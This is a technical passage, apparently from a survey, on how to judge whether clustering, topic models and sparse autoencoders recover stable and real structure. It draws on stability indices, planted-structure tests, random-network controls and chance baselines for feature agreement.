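A model with 40 topics may divide the themes of a 20-topic model more finely, add themes that the smaller model leaves out, or group the material into themes that don't match the smaller model's. As described earlier, many analysts try several numbers of topics and keep the one at which the results agree best.

### Choosing the number of clusters by stability

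When new samples are not available, analysts cluster altered versions of the data, such as subsamples. Von Luxburg points out that very small subsamples can destroy the clusters, while altering the data only very slightly gives the same result every time, whatever k is.

Fang and Wang proposed one such index in 2012. Haslbeck and Wulff describe its steps:

1. Draw two bootstrap samples and cluster each into k clusters.
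2. Assign every original point to a cluster in both clusterings. With k-means, this is the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. Calculate the share of pairs of points that one clustering puts together and the other separates.
4. Repeat many times, average the shares, and choose the k with the lowest average.

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, treat the problem as one of prediction. They split the data into a training half and a test half and cluster both. They then check whether the training centres keep together the pairs of points that share a cluster in the test half:

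ps(k) = min (pairs in a test cluster that the training centres keep together) / (all pairs in that test cluster)

The minimum is over the k test clusters. Suppose there are two test clusters, one with four points and one with five. The training centres keep the first together but assign one point of the second to a different cluster. All six pairs in the first cluster stay together, but only six of the ten in the second do, so the prediction strength is 0.6. Averaging over the clusters would give 0.8 and partly hide the split in the second cluster.

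Prediction strength is always 1 for a single cluster, so choosing the highest value would be pointless. Tibshirani and Walther instead choose the largest k with a value of at least 0.8 or 0.9. They prove that with enough data from well-separated balls of equal size, the value approaches 1 at the correct k and is at most about ⅔ above it. They also simulated 50 datasets of each of several kinds, with these results for k-means:

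| Simulated data | Correct number | Times found | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters in 2 dimensions | 3 | 49 | 4 clusters |
| Three clusters in 1,000 dimensions | 3 | 50 | none |
| Two long, narrow clusters | 2 | 27 | 4 clusters |
| Four overlapping clusters | 4 | 1 | 1 cluster |

Tibshirani and Walther's method finds too many clusters when k-means cuts long ones into pieces, and too few when clusters overlap. Comparing two halves of the data mainly detects points that were wrongly separated. It can miss groups that were wrongly merged, because the halves still agree if both merge the same two groups. Tibshirani and Walther therefore describe their choice as the largest number of clusters that the data can reliably predict, which may be smaller than the number that exist.

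They also examined gene activity in tumours from 85 breast cancer patients, which an earlier study had sorted into at least four classes. With hierarchical clustering, the prediction strength was only 0.53 for two clusters and 0.34 for four. The four classes could still be real, since each half of the data contained only about 42 patients.

### Why an index can favour few or many clusters

Some disagreement between clusterings depends only on k. The table shows how much two unrelated clusterings of a large dataset would disagree if all their clusters were equally large:

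| Clusters | Pairs treated differently | Points labelled differently after the best relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 50 | 4% | 98% |

Counting differently labelled points favours few clusters, which probably explains why von Luxburg finds that instability rises with k even in evenly spread data with no clusters. Counting pairs of points, as Fang and Wang do, instead favours many clusters once k is large.

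One correction is to divide the instability by its value on data without clusters, which an analyst can make by shuffling each variable separately. Another is to divide it by its value after randomly permuting the cluster labels. Haslbeck and Wulff's correction for cluster sizes, described earlier, is similar to the second. They tested it on 100 simulated datasets of each kind, with k ranging from 2 to 50. With seven round clusters, Fang and Wang's index always chose 20 or more, while the corrected index chose seven 87 times and eight 13 times. With seven long clusters, the corrected index was right 38 times, while a method that fits bell-shaped clusters and doesn't use stability was right every time.

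Von Luxburg wrote in 2010 that, in her experience, such corrections often made no difference, though she had not studied this thoroughly. They probably matter most when the analyst considers a wide range of k.

A corrected index can still select a number of clusters that is stable but wrong. Akhanli and Hennig (2020), in *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters*, therefore combine stability with measures chosen for the purpose of the clustering. Someone who wants to find similar images needs clusters with small internal distances, even if there are no gaps between them. A biologist who wants to distinguish species needs gaps between the clusters and no large gaps inside them, because a gap within a species would suggest that the organisms on either side do not exchange genes. The two purposes can require different numbers of clusters for the same data.

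### Choosing the number of topics

Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014), in *How Many Topics?*, adapted the approach to topic models. For each number of topics, they fitted non-negative matrix factorization to the whole collection from a fixed starting point. They then fitted it to 100 random samples of 80 per cent of the documents and matched the topics from each sample to those from the whole collection.

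To compare two topics, they calculated the Jaccard index of the top word, the top two words, and so on up to the top 20, and averaged the results. This gives more weight to the first words. For example, the lists "album, music, best, award, win" and "sport, best, win, medal, award" have a Jaccard index of 0.43, but averaging from the top word to the top five gives only 0.15 because the lists share none of their first two words.

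They tried 2 to 12 topics on eight collections that people had already sorted into categories:

| Collection | Categories | Numbers of topics with high stability |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 5 | 5 |
| BBC sport | 5 | 4, then 5 |
| *Guardian*, 2013 | 6 | 3 and 6 |
| *Irish Times*, 2013 | 7 | 2 and 7 |
| *New York Times*, 1999 | 4 | low at 4 |
| *New York Times*, 2003 | 7 | 2, 4 and 7 |
| Wikipedia, broad subjects | 6 | 2 and 4 |
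| Wikipedia, narrow subjects | 10 | 5 and 10 |

The number of categories is among the peaks in six of the eight collections. But six collections have more than one peak, and an analyst without the categories would not know which to choose. Some peaks are also of little use. At two topics, the model often found one small, distinctive topic and put everything else in the other.

The low score for the 1999 *New York Times* articles seems to come from the sport articles, which often, but not always, split into baseball and basketball. The model's topics were unstable when there were four of them, even though people had sorted the articles into four categories. The number of topics that gives stable results can therefore differ from the number of categories that is useful.

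A larger model can also add topics even when a smaller one has a high stability score. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, a 2025 study that used Greene and colleagues' method, settled on 20 topics, although stability remained high above 25. The 40-topic model also had separate topics for stroke, stem cells and sleep problems. A doctor looking for research on stroke would presumably prefer the larger model.

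### Adding features from a wider SAE to a narrower one

For SAEs, the corresponding choice is the width. Leask and colleagues tested whether any width gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, which they call canonical. They compared eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 features.

Stitching tests completeness by adding a feature from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies something the narrower SAE was missing and is called a novel feature. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already contained much the same information, and the feature is called a reconstruction feature. For example, suppose the correct activation along some direction is 3 and the narrower SAE produces 2.8. Adding a feature that contributes another 2.9 gives 5.7, which raises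 the squared error from 0.04 to 7.29. A reconstruction feature therefore has to replace its counterparts in the narrower SAE.

Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the features were sorted by decoder cosine. On GPT-2, features whose cosine with their closest counterpart was below 0.7 usually reduced the error when added. For two SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the best cut-off was 0.4, which is another reason not to treat 0.7 as universal.

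Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the narrowest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. Between SAEs of the same width, 94 per cent of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, so differences between runs probably explain only a small part of the mismatch. Some mismatch is unavoidable, though, because the narrowest SAE has only 768 features, too few for each of the 1,536 to have a separate counterpart.

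Leask and colleagues gradually turned the SAE with 768 features into one with 12,288 by adding novel features and exchanging groups of similar ones. The reconstruction error fell with every doubling of width, from 2.72 at the narrowest to 1.14 at the widest. The last doubling still reduced it from 1.21, so there was no sign that the list of features was complete.

### Why sparsity rewards compound features

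Wider SAEs also combine features that narrower ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using six perpendicular directions, one for each of three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). It represents a blue square as the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions.

If the inputs combine three colours with three shapes, an SAE with six features can learn one for each colour and each shape, and every input then needs two active features. An SAE with nine features can learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", and every input then needs only one. Both SAEs reconstruct all the inputs perfectly, so a preference for sparsity favours the second, even if colour and shape are independent in the data. This is mainly a problem of wide SAEs, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of separate colours and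 shapes. Ten colours and ten shapes require 20 separate features or 100 compound ones.

The cosine between "blue square" and each of "blue" and "square" is 1/√2, or 0.71, so the compound feature narrowly counts as a match for both. Consistent with this example, Leask and colleagues found reconstruction features that were similar to several features in a narrower SAE. A compound of three equal parts would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each part. It would count as novel under the cosine rule although it contains no new information, so the number of novel features may be somewhat too high.

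To look for parts inside features, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It rebuilt the direction for "Albert Einstein" from features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It also split "rugby" into parts that included sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

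As a check, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a set of parts and chose which of five SAE features they best fitted. It was right 73 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The parts also resembled features that an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features learned directly from GPT-2, which supports the idea that wide SAEs combine the features of narrower ones.

The meta-SAE result is good evidence that the features of a wide SAE can be divided, but weaker evidence that the parts are the network's real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the features' directions. Its parts also depend on its own width and sparsity, and a wider meta-SAE might well learn "German scientist" as a single part. One of the parts of "Android operating system" was Californian cities, which looks more like an association than part of the concept.

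Leask and colleagues conclude that users should try several widths and keep the one that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces a general feature with several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues observed this with base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. One feature for base64 text became three in a wider SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Together, the specific features still cover the same text as the general one.

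Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, instead leaves gaps in the general feature. For example, a dog feature might not activate for labradors. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate feature responded to that name instead.

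Sparsity can also favour the general feature over the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this happens for several related concepts that occur together, such as k kinds of fruit. They assume that the kinds share a "fruit" direction and that each adds a perpendicular difference of length α. If every active feature costs λ, separate features cost kλ and reconstruct perfectly. A single fruit feature costs λ but misses all the differences, for an error of kα². The fruit feature is cheaper if

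λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two fruits and α = 0.5, this happens when λ exceeds 0.5. With only one fruit it never happens, because a specific feature adds no more to the loss than the general one. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but it removes the specific features, whereas the absorption Chanin and colleagues describe makes the general feature fail to activate on some inputs where it should. A claim that an SAE "reduces absorption" therefore needs to specify which kind.

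### Do nested SAEs solve the problem?

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep general and specific features in the same dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

Here x̂₁ uses only the first and smallest group of features, x̂₂ uses the first two groups, and so on.

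The dog and labrador example shows why this discourages gaps. A labrador's activation is again the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose the smallest dictionary has only a dog feature and the full dictionary has two features. If the dog feature stays off for labradors, the smallest dictionary outputs nothing for a labrador and its error is 2. If the dog feature stays on, the error is 1. The full dictionary can reach zero error either way, so the nested loss is lower when the dog feature stays on for labradors, although a preference for fewer active features favours keeping it off.

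The Matryoshka SAEs, trained on Gemma 2 2B, had 65,536 features, and their smallest nested dictionary had 2,048. The absorption test used a simple classifier trained to detect a token's first letter from the network's activations. It measured how often the SAE feature for that letter failed to respond because a more specific feature had taken over. With 40 active features per token, the rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one feature per letter on average, instead of three.

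The drawbacks were small, with the Matryoshka SAE explaining 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72 and taking about 50 per cent longer to train. But first letters are an unusually clear-cut test, since each word has exactly one and anyone can check it.

Later results are more mixed. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE on image data. Matryoshka SAEs were better at keeping a general feature active alongside a specific one, but a softer form of absorption remained: the general feature became weaker as the specific one became stronger. Its strength was therefore still a poor guide to how clearly the general concept was present. In the type of SAE that Bussmann and colleagues use, the supposedly general features were not reliably more general than the specific ones.

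*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested the expectation that features in Matryoshka SAEs run from general to specific, using SAEs for Google's Gemma 3. If they do, different criteria for judging a summary should share more of the early features. The overlap was highest in the first fifth of the dictionary but lowest in the second fifth, which offers little support for a steady progression. *Tree SAE* (2026) also describes an artificial hierarchy that a Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct, although Bussmann and colleagues' SAE had recovered a simpler one.

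Matryoshka training thus seems to reduce the most obvious gaps without guaranteeing a good hierarchy. The widths agree by design because the narrow dictionary is part of the wide one, so their agreement doesn't show that a second run would learn the same narrow dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that methods are still needed to make Matryoshka SAE features more stable.

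### Features in different language models

The network under study can also change in size. Decoder cosines then no longer work, because the angle between a direction in a 512-neuron layer and one in a 768-neuron layer is undefined. Even if the layers are the same size, two separately trained networks can store the same concepts in different directions.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, therefore matched features by their activations on the same text. They then compared how the matched features were arranged in each network, using measures that ignore rotation. If two networks arrange features similarly, and the directions for "dog" and "cat" are close in one but far from "tax", the same should hold in the other. The arrangements were significantly more similar than expected by chance, which suggests that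 different language models organise many concepts in similar ways.

Individual lists of features can still differ greatly, because two networks can have the same overall arrangement even if their SAEs divide it up differently. Similarly, two topic models can have different topics but place the same documents close together. The comparison covers only features that have a match, so a high score doesn't show how many features lack one. Zhang and colleagues mention later work that trained a single SAE on several models at once. This avoids the matching step, but the models then share a list of features partly because of the training method.

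SAEs trained on different networks can find different features because the networks themselves differ. In CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, Grandien and colleagues found a feature for "pool" that covered both swimming pools and billiards, which they attribute to the shared word in the captions. A network trained without captions would be unlikely to group the two, so an SAE trained on that network would not be at fault for lacking the feature.

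### A finer map or a different one

A clustering with more clusters doesn't contradict one with fewer if each of its clusters lies within a single cluster of the other, as provinces lie within countries. For the points 0, 2, 5 and 6, the best two clusters are {0, 2} and {5, 6}, and the best three are {0}, {2} and {5, 6}. The second clustering is a refinement of the first because it only splits {0, 2}.

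For six evenly spaced points, 1 to 6, the best two clusters are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, but the best three are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Increasing the number of clusters from two to three therefore puts points 3 and 4, which were separate, in the same cluster. Both clusterings are reasonable summaries, but at most one can correctly show whether 3 and 4 are the same kind of thing.

The *Guardian* topics look like a refinement. With three topics, the model merged books, fashion and music into one and politics and business into another, and with six it had topics corresponding to all six sections of the newspaper. SAE features that split cleanly are also a refinement, but novel features are more like additions that cover what the smaller SAE missed.

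Compound features are harder to classify. "Blue square" falls under both "blue" and "square", so the nine compound features can't each be assigned to just one of the six separate features. The two sets still give equivalent descriptions of every coloured shape in the training data, but they can differ on new data. If green triangles never appeared during training, the six separate features can still represent one, but the SAE with compound features has no feature for it.

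With absorption, the narrower SAE's feature for female words is active on "Lily" but the wider SAE's is not, even though both SAEs receive the same activations from the language model. A researcher who used the feature as a detector for female words would therefore miss "Lily" with the wider SAE, although that SAE reconstructs the activations better.

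## Tests where the right answer is known: planted structure and no structure

Researchers cannot directly check whether the components found in real articles, galaxies or language models are right, but they can in two artificial settings. In a planted test, they generate data from components they chose, run the method, and measure how well it recovers them. In a null test, they remove the structure they are looking for, for example by drawing all points from a single cloud or giving a language model random weights. Any score the method still gets must come from something other than that structure.

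### Topics planted in artificial documents

Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, planted ten topics in artificial documents, using the random process that LDA assumes. They tried five kinds of topics, from completely separate to heavily overlapping. For each kind, they generated 50 collections of 1,000 documents from the same topics and ran LDA 50 times on each collection, with a new seed and document order every time.

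They compared every fit with the true topics to measure recovery, and the first fit with the other 49 to measure repeatability. Two of their similarity measures, the Jaccard index and rank-biased overlap, use only the top ten words. The third, Jensen-Shannon similarity, uses the probabilities of all 1,000 words in the vocabulary. From the mean m and variance v of the scores for a collection, they calculated

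instability = √((1 − m)² + v²)

and averaged this over the 50 collections. The index is 0 if every score is a perfect 1. The variance hardly affects it, because scores between 0 and 1 have a small variance. If half the scores are 0.6 and half are 0.8, the variance is only 0.01, and the index is 0.3002 instead of 0.3. It is therefore little more than one minus the average similarity.

The fits generally resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics. When compared on the full word probabilities, this was true for all five kinds of topics. One likely reason is that all 50 fits used the same documents. If a word is more common in those documents than its true probability implies, every fit will reproduce the excess and so share the same error. The fits also used the software's default settings, which may not suit the process that generated the documents.

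Completely separate topics were an exception when only the top ten words counted, and the fits matched the truth about as well as they matched each other, or slightly better. This result is hard to interpret because each topic consists of 100 equally probable words, so its top ten is arbitrary. Two random choices of ten would share only one word on average, so the close match must depend on how the analysis breaks these ties.

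Repeatability was more useful for choosing the number of topics. Instability usually reached a minimum or levelled off near the true number, ten, though this was not clear for the topics that overlapped most. On real posts from 20 newsgroups, the top words were most repeatable at about 20 topics. The full probabilities were most repeatable at 13, the smallest number that Magsarjav and colleagues tried.

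### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

A method that recovers the truth must also be fairly repeatable if it returns exactly as many components as there are. If two fits each lie within a distance of 0.1 from the truth, they can be at most 0.2 apart. There is no such limit in the other direction, because a hundred fits can be identical and all far from the truth. All four combinations occur:

| | Right | Wrong |
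|---|---|---|
| Stable | k-means with two clusters on two elongated clouds | k-means with four clusters on the same two clouds |
| Unstable | SAEs with twice as many features as true directions | k-means with four clusters on three clouds, from a single random start |

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) includes an example with two elongated clouds of points. K-means separates the clouds almost perfectly with two clusters, but with four it cuts through the middle of each cloud, where the points are densest. Yet a method that compares two halves of the data selected four clusters, and another that compares subsamples selected six.

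Resampling fails here because K-means cuts the clouds in nearly the same places in every large sample, so tiny differences presumably decide which number of clusters looks best. Mourer and colleagues instead moved every point by a small random amount, which pushes many points across a boundary in a dense region but few across a boundary in a gap. Only the division into two clusters remained stable.

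They combined this with a second requirement, that the clusters should not have stable subdivisions. Their criterion, Stadion, is the stability of the clustering minus the average stability of the divisions that k-means finds inside its clusters. When they replaced the added noise with bootstrap samples, Stadion chose one cluster for the two clouds, so the second requirement alone was not enough. One version of Stadion found the correct number of clusters for k-means on 50 of 73 artificial datasets, compared with 45 for the method that splits the data in half and 20 for the one that uses subsamples.

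The clusters can be wrong even when the number of clusters is correct. In one of their datasets with four clusters, both resampling methods chose four. But k-means with four centres split the large cluster and merged two small ones, and its adjusted Rand index against the true clusters was 0.58. With three centres, the index was 0.92.

In the example of an unstable and wrong result, the data have three clusters but k-means was given four centres. With a single random start per run, the result varied: k-means split any one of the three clusters in two, or cut the left one into three pieces and merged the other two. More restarts would make the result more repeatable, but four clusters would still be wrong.

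A result can be right but unstable when a method returns more components than it needs. In synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, each overly wide SAE found nearly all the true directions, but the surplus features differed between runs.

### Features planted for SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on a harder task. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding together about 20 of them, each scaled by a positive amount. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct width and the correct average number of active features.

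When all the planted features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any feature in the BatchTopK SAE.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

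Differences in how often features occur help explain how an SAE can miss over 90 per cent of them and still reconstruct fairly well. In Korznikov and colleagues' distribution, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for about 99 per cent. An SAE that found only the common features would therefore lose little reconstruction accuracy, but it would be poor at finding a rare, dangerous feature.

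In this test, the number of active features also varied between data points and no strengths were negative, which removed two advantages that TopK had in Song and colleagues' experiment. TopK still performed best, though it was compared with different methods. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active features allows fewer alternative solutions.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on data with 256 planted features. None recovered all 256, and 156 of the SAEs recovered none at a cosine threshold of 0.95. Reconstruction was still almost perfect. The SAEs used 10 to 28 times as many active features as had generated the data, so they could reconstruct each point by combining many wrong directions.

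Better training would not necessarily recover the true features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* analyses an idealised model with unlimited data and finds that the objective can reward merging or splitting the true features, so even an SAE that reached the optimum could have the wrong features.

### Clusters in data without clusters

Consensus clustering, which counts how often pairs of items land in the same cluster across subsamples, can produce clear-cut clusters from data that have none. In a 2014 simulation, researchers spread about 300 artificial samples evenly over a circle and ran k-means on 250 random subsamples. Divisions into two, three and four clusters all looked stable. When they arranged 100 samples in a square, four clusters looked especially convincing, apparently because each corner fixed the position of one cluster.

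An evenly filled circle is a fairly weak control for gene data, because genes that rise and fall together stretch the cloud of samples in some directions, which makes it easier to divide in the same place every time. The researchers therefore generated 50 more datasets from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same gene correlations as 202 samples of glioblastoma, a brain tumour. A typical dataset gave four clusters that looked as clear as those in the real data, where an earlier study had reported four subtypes.

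A check popular in the field did not expose the error on new data. The researchers selected 551 genes that best distinguished the four false clusters, then looked at the same genes in nine other datasets without clusters. In all nine, the genes and samples again seemed to form four matching groups, because the correlations between genes were real and carried over to every dataset even though the clusters were false. Clustering the new samples without using the old ones to select genes would avoid this particular error.

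*M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) turned the comparison with unclustered data into a statistical test. The test uses the share of pairs that are neither nearly always together nor nearly always apart. In the earlier example with points A to E, three of the ten pairs were ambiguous (A and C, B and C, and C and D), so the share is 0.3. A low share suggests stable clusters. But on data with no clusters, the share kept falling as more clusters were requested, so ten, the highest number tested, looked best.

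M3C calculates the same share on many simulated datasets, each a single Gaussian cluster with the gene correlations of the real data. For each number of clusters, the p-value is the estimated probability that such a dataset would be at least as stable as the real one by this measure. John and colleagues applied M3C to seven published datasets. Two of them, on lupus and breast cancer, showed no significant structure (lowest p-values 0.15 and 0.27), although the original studies had reported seven subtypes in each.

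The glioblastoma clusters did better, with p-values of 0.0006 for four clusters and 0.007 for five. These are evidence of structure, though the crisp picture alone was not good evidence. However, a low p-value is evidence only against a single bell-shaped cloud, and a lopsided cloud without gaps might also produce a low p-value.

### SAEs trained on random networks

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it cannot find learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared TopK SAEs on trained Pythia models with SAEs on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. In a third, they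 used the weights from before training.

A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether marked words in a passage had activated the feature. In the larger Pythia models, the scores for trained and random networks were surprisingly similar, as were several reconstruction measures. The random versions of the smaller models scored noticeably lower than the trained versions.

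In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. The network could then no longer identify two occurrences of "dog" as the same word. The random networks still could, and this may be enough to produce features that are easy to explain.

A short calculation shows how structure in the text can survive random weights. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz. A layer that multiplies it by a random table W gives

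Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z stay exactly as sparse. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so this isn't the full explanation. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks could even make their inputs appear sparser.

Training does seem to change what the features respond to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they stayed tied to one or a few. A feature for a single word can get an excellent explanation score without showing that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the average score cannot show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. Agreement between seeds may be a better test, since hardly any features recurred in the random-network control by Gerasimov and colleagues.

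### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and instead held parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. Their "frozen decoder" keeps its random starting directions while the encoder is trained. The "frozen encoder" keeps its random weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the "soft-frozen decoder", each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

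They trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active per token. The table shows the BatchTopK results. For the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, it reports the better of two kinds of random start. The probing columns show how accurately a simple classifier can detect concepts such as sentiment from one or five SAE features, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

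| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explanations were almost as accurate for the best baseline (0.87) as for the fully trained SAEs (0.90). But no single baseline matches fully trained SAEs on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match them is a little too strong. Among the baselines, the soft-frozen decoder is best at reconstruction and editing, and the frozen decoder is best at probing. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and SAE types, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance every time, better one-feature probing 21 times and better editing 20 times.

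The results still seriously weaken such scores as evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen decoder has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of being able to reach a given randomly chosen direction. Two soft-frozen SAEs with different seeds would therefore probably share very few features, yet both would do well on most of these tests.

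Frozen versions of TopK SAEs were competitive too. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success with planted features doesn't carry over to real networks. But if the scores can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, they also can't show that TopK failed to find the right ones.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Ordinary SAEs can also stay close to their random start early in training. After 5 per cent of its training, one of Korznikov and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, but most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. This may help to explain a result in *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*. When training was short, reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity between seeds was within 1.5 per cent of that between random dictionaries.

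The random baseline depends on the size of the dictionary. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. The best match for a direction among n random ones is much closer, with a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln n / d)

If two dictionaries consist of random directions, a feature in one has a cosine similarity of about 0.16 with its closest match in the other when each has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 0.36 when each has 4,096 features in 128 dimensions. A similarity of 0.36 between seeds would therefore be well above chance in the first case but no better than chance in the second. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* uses this kind of baseline.

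Some studies now report a baseline alongside the score. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, compares three seeds per network with a pair of random dictionaries of the same size. It also reports how well the activations of matched features correlate.

Random directions may be too easy a baseline. A network's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two SAEs could be more alike than random dictionaries only because both concentrate on the same part of the space. If the directions filled only 450 of 768 dimensions, the similarity expected by chance for 16,384 features would rise from 0.16 to about 0.21. A stricter control is to draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for some of their frozen decoders. Another is to train an SAE on random data with that covariance, as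 Li did for vision encoders.

### How far artificial data resemble real data

The artificial documents are much simpler than real text. With Magsarjav and colleagues' settings, nearly every document is about a single topic. In one of the five kinds of topics, two words drawn at random from the same topic would be identical about 91 per cent of the time. A typical document on such a topic would consist mostly of one word, repeated a hundred times or more, and most of the topic's "top ten" words would have almost no probability. Poor recovery of such lists is weak evidence about topics in newspaper articles. The more general result, that runs can agree on the same error, does not depend on these settings.

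Korznikov and colleagues planted features that are independent of each other, whereas real features such as "dog" and "labrador" often occur together. They argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. They also tested the four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data with correlated features, and TopK still did best. With 20 active features, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three. With 100 active features, it rose to 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others.

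In another respect, the first test may be harder than recovering features from a real network. An encoder estimates each feature's strength from a single weighted sum, which the other active features disturb. With 20 active features and random directions in 100 dimensions, the typical disturbance is about √20/√100 = 0.45 times the strength of one feature. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it would be √160/√2304 = 0.26. A trained network may also arrange its features so that the ones that often occur together interfere less. The recovery rate of 7 to 9 per cent is therefore not an estimate of what SAEs recover from language models.

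All these planted tests also assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, so good results would not show that an SAE can handle concepts that form circles or curves, such as the days of the week in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments.

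## Methods that make runs agree, and whether the agreement is evidence

The easiest way to make runs agree is to use the same seed every time. This lets other people reproduce a calculation, but the components depend on the seed as much as before. For example, if k-means always starts with centers at 0, 5 and 6 on the points 0, 2, 5 and 6, it always returns the worse of the two partitions. To judge a method that makes runs agree, we therefore need to know why they agree.

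### Keeping the most typical run

Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, run LDA many times and keep the run that resembles the others most, which they call the prototype. To compare runs, they pool the topics and cluster them by the overlap of their words. Ideally, every cluster contains exactly one topic from each run. The cost of a cluster measures how far it is from this ideal:

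U = (1/R) × Σ|tᵣ − 1| × Σtᵣ

R is the number of runs, tᵣ is the number of topics that run r contributes to the cluster, and both sums go over the runs. With four runs, a cluster with one topic from each costs 0. A cluster that lacks a topic from one run costs ¼ × 1 × 3 = 0.75, and a topic on its own costs ¼ × 3 × 1 = 0.75. An algorithm chooses the clusters with the lowest total cost, and the similarity of the runs is

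S-CLOP = 1 − (total cost) / (total cost if every topic were on its own)

For four runs with 50 topics each, the denominator is 200 × 0.75 = 150. In an example with 7,657 articles from *USA Today*, the total penalty was 25, so the score was 1 − 25/150 = 0.83. For two runs, the score is the share of topics that the clustering pairs one to one.

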